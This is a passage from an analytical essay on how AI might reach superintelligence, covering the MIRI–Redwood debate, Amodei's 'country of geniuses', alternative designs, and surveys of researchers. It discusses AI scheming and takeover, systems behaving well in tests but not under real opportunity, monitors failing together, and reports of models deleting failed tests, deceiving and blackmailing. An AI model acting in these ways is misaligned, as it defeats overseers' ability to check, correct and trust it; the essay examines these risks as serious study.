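Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on ways to keep possibly misaligned AI under control, objected in the comments on MIRI's essay that the claim is false for most familiar tasks, including chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising a dog in a picture. Once AI could do these tasks, it either took years to far surpass humans or still had not done so after years. Even Go fits the claim only if "doing it at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals.

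A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole and gave figures that contradict it. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took around eight years to do the same, starting in 2009, and image recognition took about five, starting in 2012.

The defender then argued for a narrower version of the claim. Suppose a job requires someone to spot dogs with an error rate below 10%, and skilled humans manage 5%. AlexNet wasn't accurate enough to do the job at all. The first program that could was immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never got tired. This is true, but the program's superiority is only quantitative, since it recognizes the same dogs that people do at a lower cost. The example doesn't support the claim that AI will quickly surpass human experts and think in ways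 they can't follow.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, explained why it matters whether AI systems about as good as people at programming, AI research and other remote work exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. If they do, everyone would know that AI was a huge deal before superintelligence arrived. Researchers could study how misalignment arises, get the human-level systems to work on alignment, and use them for jobs too sensitive to give to anything smarter. Shlegeris still thought an AI takeover was about 35% likely, far below MIRI's figure for extinction.

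Another comment in the discussion gave about a 60% chance that AI systems won't scheme against people in most situations until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. It gave about a 35% chance that this happens and people also have enough time to hand alignment research over to such systems successfully.

One of the essay's editors replied that the distinction between fast and slow arrival didn't belong in a short introduction, since most readers weren't asking about it and the conclusion was probably the same either way. Shlegeris thought ordinary readers would easily understand the difference between superintelligence appearing suddenly and appearing after years of human-level AI. He was right that the omission matters, because MIRI's claim that developers will have "little time to iterate" is much easier to believe without those intermediate years.

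### Whether lessons from weaker systems would hold

Bostrom's book begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One sparrow wants to learn how to tame owls first. Most of the flock goes to look for an egg anyway, and the few who stay behind find it hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Years of human-level AI before superintelligence would at least give researchers something to practise on.

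Yudkowsky argued that it would not be enough. He compared developers to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Experience with the baby dragon helps only if the lessons also apply to the adult, and the city can't find out whether they do until a mistake would be fatal. He argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred.

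Shlegeris agreed that some risk was unavoidable, but said the story didn't show that the lessons would probably fail. He argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that the lessons' success depends on whether the two situations differ in some relevant way. He saw two separate thresholds, one where AI systems start plotting against people and another where they could succeed.

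If AI systems start plotting long before they can overpower humanity, researchers can catch weak systems doing it and test remedies. If they start long after, researchers will have extremely capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with the problem. The worst case is that systems start plotting just as they become able to overpower humanity, but Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect that. Individual humans are clever enough to plot but not to overpower humanity. The Hugging Face break-in fits his first case in one respect, since systems too weak to take over did something alarming that people could then investigate.

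The best reply came from another commenter, who imagined a satellite with a test mode and a launch mode that run substantially different code. Engineers can test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode, so they learn little from a perfect test record. A superintelligence might be similar because it could recognise whether an opportunity to take over was real, so it could behave well in every test and badly when it had a real opportunity. This is a serious problem for systems that are already plotting, but it may still be possible to prevent the plotting earlier, as Shlegeris hopes.

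Yudkowsky illustrated his pessimism with hypothetical numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, imagine another six in advance and miss the remaining six. Two thirds of their solutions survive the changes they missed, but a third fail, and he concluded that everyone dies as a result.

A commenter objected that well-designed safeguards should back each other up. Suppose six safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of working. If each guards against a different fatal danger, all six must work, which has a probability of (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If all six guard against the same danger and any one is enough, the chance that they all fail is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. But the second figure holds only if the failures are independent, and a system clever enough to get past one monitor may get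 past the others in the same way.

Yudkowsky's last argument was that companies wouldn't stop to look for every problem and test every solution even if they had the time. He pointed out that Anthropic's models were already deleting tests their code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this sort of cheating for years and that better techniques seemed to be reducing it. He claimed only that developers could learn from weaker systems, and he agreed that what they actually did would probably be "wildly more reckless" than what he had described.

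## Expert-level AI workforces and new designs as alternatives to both views

Some influential people in AI hold views that fit neither description. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a system that resembles today's LLMs, matches or exceeds the best human experts, and runs as millions of fast copies. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, Steven Byrnes and Ilya Sutskever each think human-level AI will need a different design from the LLM. Those who expect a less familiar system don't necessarily fear it more. Amodei thinks a fairly familiar system could be extremely dangerous, while LeCun thinks an unfamiliar one would be safer than what we have now.

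### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He means a model, probably similar in form to today's LLMs, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory experiments. It works alone on tasks that take days or weeks and asks questions when it needs to, as a good employee would. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and Amodei calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

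He based the speed on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. That measures how fast a system produces text, not how fast it finishes a job. A system that needs ten attempts to get a page right is only one to ten times as fast as a person.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei gave the country 50 million members, each "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. That comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, although some critics say Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence. But his argument depends much more on the number and speed of the copies than on how far each one surpasses the best human.

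Suppose each copy is only as good as the best human, so that any advantage comes from numbers and speed. Suppose also that a research programme takes 200 top scientists ten years. They spend four years waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and equipment to arrive. They spend another year on a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't shorten it. The remaining five years, or 1,000 person-years of work, can be divided among any number of workers.

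| Who does the thinking | Chain of reasoning | Divisible work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scientists | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 copies at human speed | 1 year | 0.1 years | 4 years | 5.1 years |
| 200 copies at 10 times human speed | 0.1 years | 0.5 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 0.1 years | 0.01 years | 4 years | 4.11 years |

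With both advantages, the copies do six years of thinking in about forty days, without having any idea that the best human couldn't have had. But the whole programme runs only 2.4 times as fast. Running the copies at 100 times human speed would save five more weeks, because almost all the remaining time is spent waiting.

### The limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei thinks waiting is one of several limits that even a country of geniuses would face. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they ruin any forecast, however clever the forecaster. Laws, habits and governments also cause delays, and nothing can break the laws of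 physics.

He returned to the subject of institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to design so many drugs that they overload the process unless governments reform it. He also wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in that time.

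Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of this. Unlike them, Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time. For instance, AI might design an experiment on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. He predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

That prediction rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He points out that the same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise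 they could use it to edit genes.

CRISPR is good evidence that some discoveries require only that someone have the idea. The repeated success of a few scientists is weaker evidence, because one big discovery brings money, equipment and excellent students, all of which help with the next. Hindsight also makes it much easier to see which oddity in bacteria deserved attention.

In the worked example, ten times as many discoveries would require about four times as many programmes as today, with ten times as many experiments under way at any moment. Amodei thinks that most discoveries are independent enough to pursue in parallel, and that AI could learn more from each experiment. If it couldn't, reaching that rate would require many more laboratories.

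He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These positions are consistent, even though a thousand years in ten averages a hundred a year, if each line of research has a fixed delay that no amount of intelligence can remove. Research would then produce very few results in the first year, and might later produce a great many at once.

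These limits on what intelligence can achieve in the world don't show that AI would stop improving at around the level of the best experts. In a footnote, Amodei says powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI. He expects the effect to be smaller than people might imagine, because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can accomplish.

### The danger from systems at expert level

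In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when the country of geniuses appears in about 2027. The country can take ten cognitive actions for each one anyone else takes. He thinks a competent adviser would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". Fortune (2026) remarked that he did not say which threat from a century ago he had in mind.

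Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its citizens would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots, or manipulate or pay people to act for them. None of this requires a mind that humans couldn't understand. Shlegeris hoped for several years of roughly human-level AI in which researchers could study misalignment safely. If Amodei is right about the numbers, those years could themselves be dangerous.

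Supervision would be difficult even if a human expert could check any single copy's work. If checking work takes a tenth of the effort of doing it, and 50 million copies work at ten times human speed, checking everything would require 50 million full-time human experts. The copies would also be far more alike than the citizens of a real country. Fifty million people rarely agree on a plan, and usually one of them leaks it. Copies of one model come from the same training, so a dangerous flaw in one may well be present in all of them.

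Amodei disagrees with MIRI about whether these AIs would choose to take over. He thinks people who argue that training will inevitably produce power-seeking are treating a neat story as a proof. He says models learn a wide range of humanlike personalities from the human writing they train on, and later training mostly selects among those personalities instead of giving the model a single new goal.

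But Amodei doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because a personality can be destructive without being power-seeking in MIRI's sense. For example, a model might decide that it is in a video game it can win only by defeating all the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk, though not an inevitable or even probable one, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

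His forecasts of when all this could happen have moved slightly later. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away. That change is within the margin he gave Patel in an interview, when he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. His forecasts depend on the assumption that AI will keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and training. Researchers who think human-level AI needs a new design reject that assumption.

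### Designs other than the language model

Bostrom's complaint that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit on their first day also applies to Amodei's country, which might contain millions of AIs that don't retain what they learn from one task to the next. A model can use the information it has during a task, but this doesn't change the model itself, and it starts the next task afresh unless someone supplies notes. Amodei counts this temporary learning, along with ordinary retraining, among the ways AI can learn. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that many researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough for human-level AI, but they don't agree on what should replace those methods.

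LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, set out his proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central component is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. The system generates several possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the predicted outcomes. It then carries out the start of the sequence with the best score, observes the result and plans again. An ordinary LLM produces its answer one piece of text at a time, with no separate part that scores the consequences.

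LeCun argues that this would make the system steerable by design. Training an LLM to refuse a dangerous request only makes a bad answer less likely, and a user may find wording that gets around the training. In his design, engineers would build safety rules into costs that the system could not alter. A household robot, for example, would have to assign any plan that injures someone a cost high enough to rule it out.

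This is an advantage if the engineers specify the right objectives and the world model predicts correctly. A robot that doesn't recognise a child under a blanket won't rule out a plan that hurts the child. Searching for the best-scoring plan could make such mistakes worse, since a plan can score well because the model has failed to account for something bad about it.

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, made a broader objection in a 2023 reply to LeCun's paper. He thought the design was a plausible route to human-level AI, but that its alignment problem was unsolved. He argued that nobody knows how to write code for the built-in drives LeCun wanted, which were meant to make machines well disposed towards people.

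He himself expects AI that learns as the brain does. He thinks much of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing very little and learns throughout life, while other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply inborn drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people. A brain-like AI would have a similarly powerful learning system, but programmers would have to supply its drives. If they leave out whatever makes most humans care about one another, or get it wrong, he expects the AI to treat people purely as means or obstacles.

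Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, a podcast interview with Byrnes, introduces this as the next generation of AI and warns that it won't be as friendly as Anthropic's Claude seems to be today. Byrnes thinks LLMs are friendly because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, so they pick up human ways of behaving along with human knowledge. This is similar to Amodei's point about personalities, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to help much, because he thinks a system that works things out for itself, by trial and error and planning, will replace LLMs.

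Amodei's evidence doesn't settle the dispute between LeCun and Byrnes either. In a footnote, he cites LeCun as someone who thinks AI won't go rogue because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source for such an impulse. He responds with examples of existing models deceiving, blackmailing and cheating. LeCun could accept all of these examples as reasons to stop building LLMs, and Byrnes could accept them too and still argue that LeCun's machine would be worse.

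Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, comes somewhere between them. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models generalise far worse than people do. He also objected to the idea of AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job, since no human is like that. He imagined something closer to a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thought such a learner might be five to twenty years away, and declined to explain how he would build it.

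Copies of the learner could take different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. After a thousand copies had each spent a year in a different occupation, the combined system would have a thousand years of experience. Sutskever thought this could amount to superintelligence even if the AI never redesigned itself. Learning on the job would also make safety tests go out of date, because tests done before release wouldn't cover skills the system learned later, such as surgery. He favoured releasing such systems gradually, partly so that people could see how powerful they were, and hoped to make them care about all sentient life.

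LeCun, Byrnes and Sutskever all expect something different in kind from today's chatbots, but they draw very different conclusions about danger. Expecting a new kind of system therefore isn't enough to make alignment urgent, but it becomes urgent if you also think, as Byrnes does, that nobody knows how to give the system good motives and that there won't be much time to find out. He has argued that once someone gets a brain-like design to work, it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research. LeCun expects machines to reach roughly the intelligence of a cat first, leaving years to improve the safeguards.

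In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, Bostrom said that superintelligence is easier to take seriously when AI improves from year to year. If it had come from a sudden scientific discovery, he said, people would have had much less time to prepare, and getting anyone to pay attention to alignment would have been much harder. He was also encouraged that today's systems communicate in natural language and understand human concepts. A new design might not share those advantages.

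Even if progress is gradual, people may not notice when they have gone too far. The Week quotes Bostrom comparing the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which someone can fall past without seeing anything around them change. In 2026 he saw only the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself. If continual learning is the main thing missing, a laboratory could conceivably add it to an LLM, and users might see the result as the same chatbot with a better memory.

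## What surveys and insiders show about researchers' expectations

Unlike the people discussed above, most AI researchers haven't written or spoken at length about advanced AI, so it is harder to know what they expect. One complaint is that many of them picture superintelligence as only a slightly better chatbot, but it has no clear original source. The closest published statements concern only one executive's beliefs or how seriously one company's staff take the risks.

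### Statements from inside the companies

Some of Anthropic's critics argue that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't believe in superintelligence. They mean that he doubts either that intelligence far beyond the human level would bring much extra power, or that anyone could practically build it. They rely on his writing and talks since 2013, and on second-hand reports that some of his employees take the idea more seriously than he does. They think someone who expected such a mind would forecast much stranger things than the faster medical progress he predicts.

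Others replied that a country of geniuses in a datacenter already fits Bostrom's definition, so Amodei does believe in superintelligence but expects it to change the world more slowly than his critics do. He might also avoid the word because it puts people off. The replies are convincing about the definition, but the critics were using "superintelligence" for a set of beliefs, including that a clever enough system could quickly get around almost any obstacle. Either way, Amodei is a poor example of someone who expects a slightly better chatbot, since he thinks his country of geniuses could take over the world.

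Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the first stage of training LLMs, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist quotes him as writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race.

Coxon was describing how seriously his former colleagues took the consequences of their work, not what kind of system they expected. Someone can expect a mind far beyond human ability and still rarely think about it, just as most people rarely think about their own death. His "many" could also mean anything from a tenth of the staff to nine tenths.

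Coxon's own expectations are close to the qualitative view. In the same thread, which the Nigerian business site Nairametrics quotes at length, he predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint, because a slightly better chatbot would give them little reason to fear extinction.

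His financial interests make him somewhat more credible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if his criticism hurt that company. But he had only four months to get to know Anthropic.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both men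 work on safety, which attracts people who are already worried, so their posts are weak evidence of what the average engineer believes.

OpenAI's leaders also seem to expect more than a better chatbot. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects AI smarter than humans within our lifetime and, based on internal results, AI that improves itself within a few years. It also reports that he thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. This doesn't contradict Coxon, who was talking about many of the staff, not the chief scientist.

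Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects more continuity with today's systems. In the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that the debate about how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". His two priorities were a personal assistant that knows its user and an AI that can solve hard problems on its own. His view sounds the most incremental of those quoted here, but he was talking about AGI and the next few products, so he could still expect something much stranger later.

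Meta's executives have described superintelligence in very different ways. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter was mostly about a helpful assistant in a pair of glasses. In 2026 his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang clearly meant something far beyond a slightly better chatbot, although "1,000 times smarter" is not a precise measure.

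All of these people are prominent, and most chose to speak in public. Companies can also gain from seeming close to building something extraordinary, although Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. Surveys and anonymous interviews reach people with less to gain from publicity.

### Tools and agents in a survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to testing the complaint. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Participants were asked to read several texts, including one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which came out in mid-2024, so they answered between then and 2025.

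Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is much stricter than the usual definition, and AI that met it would be close to superintelligence. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the seven most relevant statements, the table shows the share of participants who agreed and the average score in each profession.

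| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
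| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

More than a third of the experts agreed with the first statement, which is the closest to the complaint, and its average score was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. A larger share expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about.

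But someone who expects a tool may still expect far more than a slightly better chatbot. For example, someone who expected the hypothetical question-answering service described earlier, which becomes far better than any specialist, would agree with Field's first statement. Field didn't ask how far AI would surpass people, so the 37% could include both people who expect very modest systems and people who expect extremely capable ones.

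Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field called the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective, respondents tended to expect AI to be a tool without goals, to think that the risks were overstated, and to believe that people could always switch AI off. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

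The correlations are too weak to divide researchers into two camps. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also gave answers from both clusters. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions.

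The comparison between professions is even less reliable. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them rated the statements. The industry averages suggest about fourteen people. The gap on switching AI off is still large enough to take seriously, but the difference between academics and industry on whether AI will be a tool could easily be due to chance.

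Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which fits the doubts about scaling in the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. This helps explain how someone can dismiss today's systems without expecting superintelligence to resemble them. In the free-response section, two participants made points that could both be right. One complained that LLMs have no motivations or objectives of their own, and another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe "are talking exclusively about LLMs".

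Field suspects some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. One term in the survey was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to expect AI systems to be tools without goals (29% against 41%).

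The paper is inconsistent about how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had. But in the results table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% must have known at least a little about it. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

Scepticism may cause unfamiliarity rather than the other way round, because someone who already thinks AI will be a tool has little reason to read about how to control an agent. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a safety fellowship, and they would naturally both know the terms and worry more.

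In a small experiment, Field had each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. If people were sceptical mainly because they hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have made some difference. However, a five-minute excerpt is a weak test, and only 87 participants got past the reading stage.

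The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, and people who think the subject is silly may ignore the invitation.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Field's later study with Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), had fewer participants and much longer answers. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

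Seventeen researchers described roughly the same future, in which a better assistant is an early stage. At first, AI tools make researchers faster. One company researcher imagined something like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that made coding five times as fast. Later, AI handles parts of a research project by itself while people decide the direction. Finally, it runs the whole cycle, from idea to result, without people.

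Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that automation would make other risks worse by speeding everything up. Seventeen interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

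Many interviewees nevertheless doubted that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Field and colleagues found technical reasons for doubt in 16 of the 25 transcripts. The most common was a shortage of computing power, and some interviewees also expected a shortage of good data. Since 20 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks, at least 11 must have done so while also doubting an explosion. It is reasonable to hold both views. For example, six interviewees worried that automated research would let one company or country get permanently ahead, which could happen without an explosion.

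Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to struggle more with having them. They tended to call the missing skill "creativity" or "research taste". Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have trouble telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, and expected AI to learn what a typical idea looks like, when the valuable ones are rare exceptions.

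One researcher's answers show why it is hard to sort people into the incremental and qualitative views. The researcher, who works at a leading company, objected to describing self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day, and expected much more gradual change. But when the interviewers asked about milestones, the same researcher suggested watching for AI that achieves things "simply beyond our comprehension", and compared humans trying to follow the AI's explanation to a ten-year-old trying to understand how a language model works.

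#### Companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, through steady improvements to their existing systems. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and to a culture in which people who don't criticise seem uninformed. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics noted that companies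 need to impress investors.

These explanations make it hard to say which group is the better guide. Company researchers know more about the latest systems, but the companies attract people who already believe in the project. Academics have less financial reason to exaggerate, but agreeing with exaggerated claims may hurt their professional standing. A professor from China and several Europeans reported much more scepticism than in Silicon Valley, although the sample is far too small to compare countries.

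The divide doesn't appear in Field's earlier survey, where people in industry were, if anything, slightly more inclined than academics to expect tools without goals. The categories probably explain the difference. "Industry" in the survey covered any engineer or researcher working on AI at a company, whereas the interviewers singled out OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

#### Systems the public might not see

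The interviewers also asked whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such systems for themselves, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on things like the company and government policy. According to the abstract, however, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve these systems for internal use. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

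Those who expected secrecy mostly thought companies wouldn't want to help their competitors, or would get more value from limited computing power by using it for their own research. One doctoral student expected companies to train a very capable model and then use it only to make cheaper ones for customers. But a startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because companies constantly need to raise money and show growing revenue.

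If the ten are right, ordinary users might keep seeing a slightly better chatbot every few months while the companies used something quite different. Outsiders' opinions about the state of AI, including those of academics who answer surveys, would then be less reliable. Several interviewees wanted companies to report on their progress in automating research, and five clearly preferred such transparency to fixed "red lines", which are limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments.

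#### Who was missing

Most of the 25 interviewees had already thought about these questions. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. They found the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from a training programme for AI safety research. They also looked for people who disagreed, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus.

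This selection makes the figure of 20 out of 25 almost useless as an estimate of what AI researchers in general think. One of the doctoral students doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. If that is true, the complaint about slightly better chatbots may be wrong, because many researchers might not picture superintelligence at all.

The way the researchers classified the answers adds some uncertainty. The first author alone devised the categories, and Claude sorted the interviewees by their views on questions such as whether companies would release their best systems. The interviews also took place a year before Coxon and Pachocki made their public statements, and long before the Hugging Face break-in.

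### Forecasts of the step beyond human level

Neither study covered how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) covers this question with a survey conducted between November 2012 and May 2013. Of the 549 people surveyed, in four groups, 170 responded.

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked people to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that AI would "greatly" surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30. The table gives each group's median answers.

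| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All responses | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 42% of the responses and were by far the most confident. Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise the conferences that the first two groups attended. If the most-cited authors are a better guide to the mainstream of the field in 2013, the mainstream view was that superintelligence had about an even chance of arriving within 30 years of human-level AI.

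The two-year figures are more informative about the disagreement between MIRI and Shlegeris over how long AI would stay near human level. All four groups thought a jump within two years was unlikely. The question allowed a low starting point, and an AI that is only as good as a typical doctor or lawyer still has to overtake the best ones before it can greatly surpass every human. That should take very little time on Yudkowsky's scale, where the village idiot and Einstein are close together, but most of these respondents apparently thought it would take longer.

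This supports only limited conclusions. "Most professions" is a weaker requirement than Bostrom's "practically every field", and a system could meet it through speed alone. The respondents estimated when AI would be much better than people, but didn't say what kind of system it would be. They also answered before LLMs existed in their present form, and some may have changed their minds since.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, and a 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. The most-cited authors gave 8% and 13%. The abstract presents the total of about one in three as the risk from moving on to superintelligence, but respondents only had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Someone who thought it would never lead to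 superintelligence could still have given a high figure, for instance because they feared autonomous weapons.

The same problem affects larger surveys about danger. Field cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. The figure doesn't show whether those respondents were imagining a mind beyond human understanding or a familiar system in the hands of a dictator.

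Small changes in wording can change survey results a lot. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 who answered chose "never". In their own survey a few years later, only 4% said there would never be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two surveys reached different people, but the wording may also explain part of the gap, because "every aspect of human intelligence" seems to include things like consciousness and a sense of humour, which most professions don't require.

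In the oldest poll they describe, from about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

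## Whether AI that does AI research would cause a sudden leap

Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey thought AI was unlikely to go from human level to far beyond it within two years. People who expect it to happen that fast are usually thinking of Good's intelligence explosion. If they are right, the systems that developers had studied would be out of date within months. The incremental view would then be wrong about how superintelligence arrives, even if the result still looked like an assistant.

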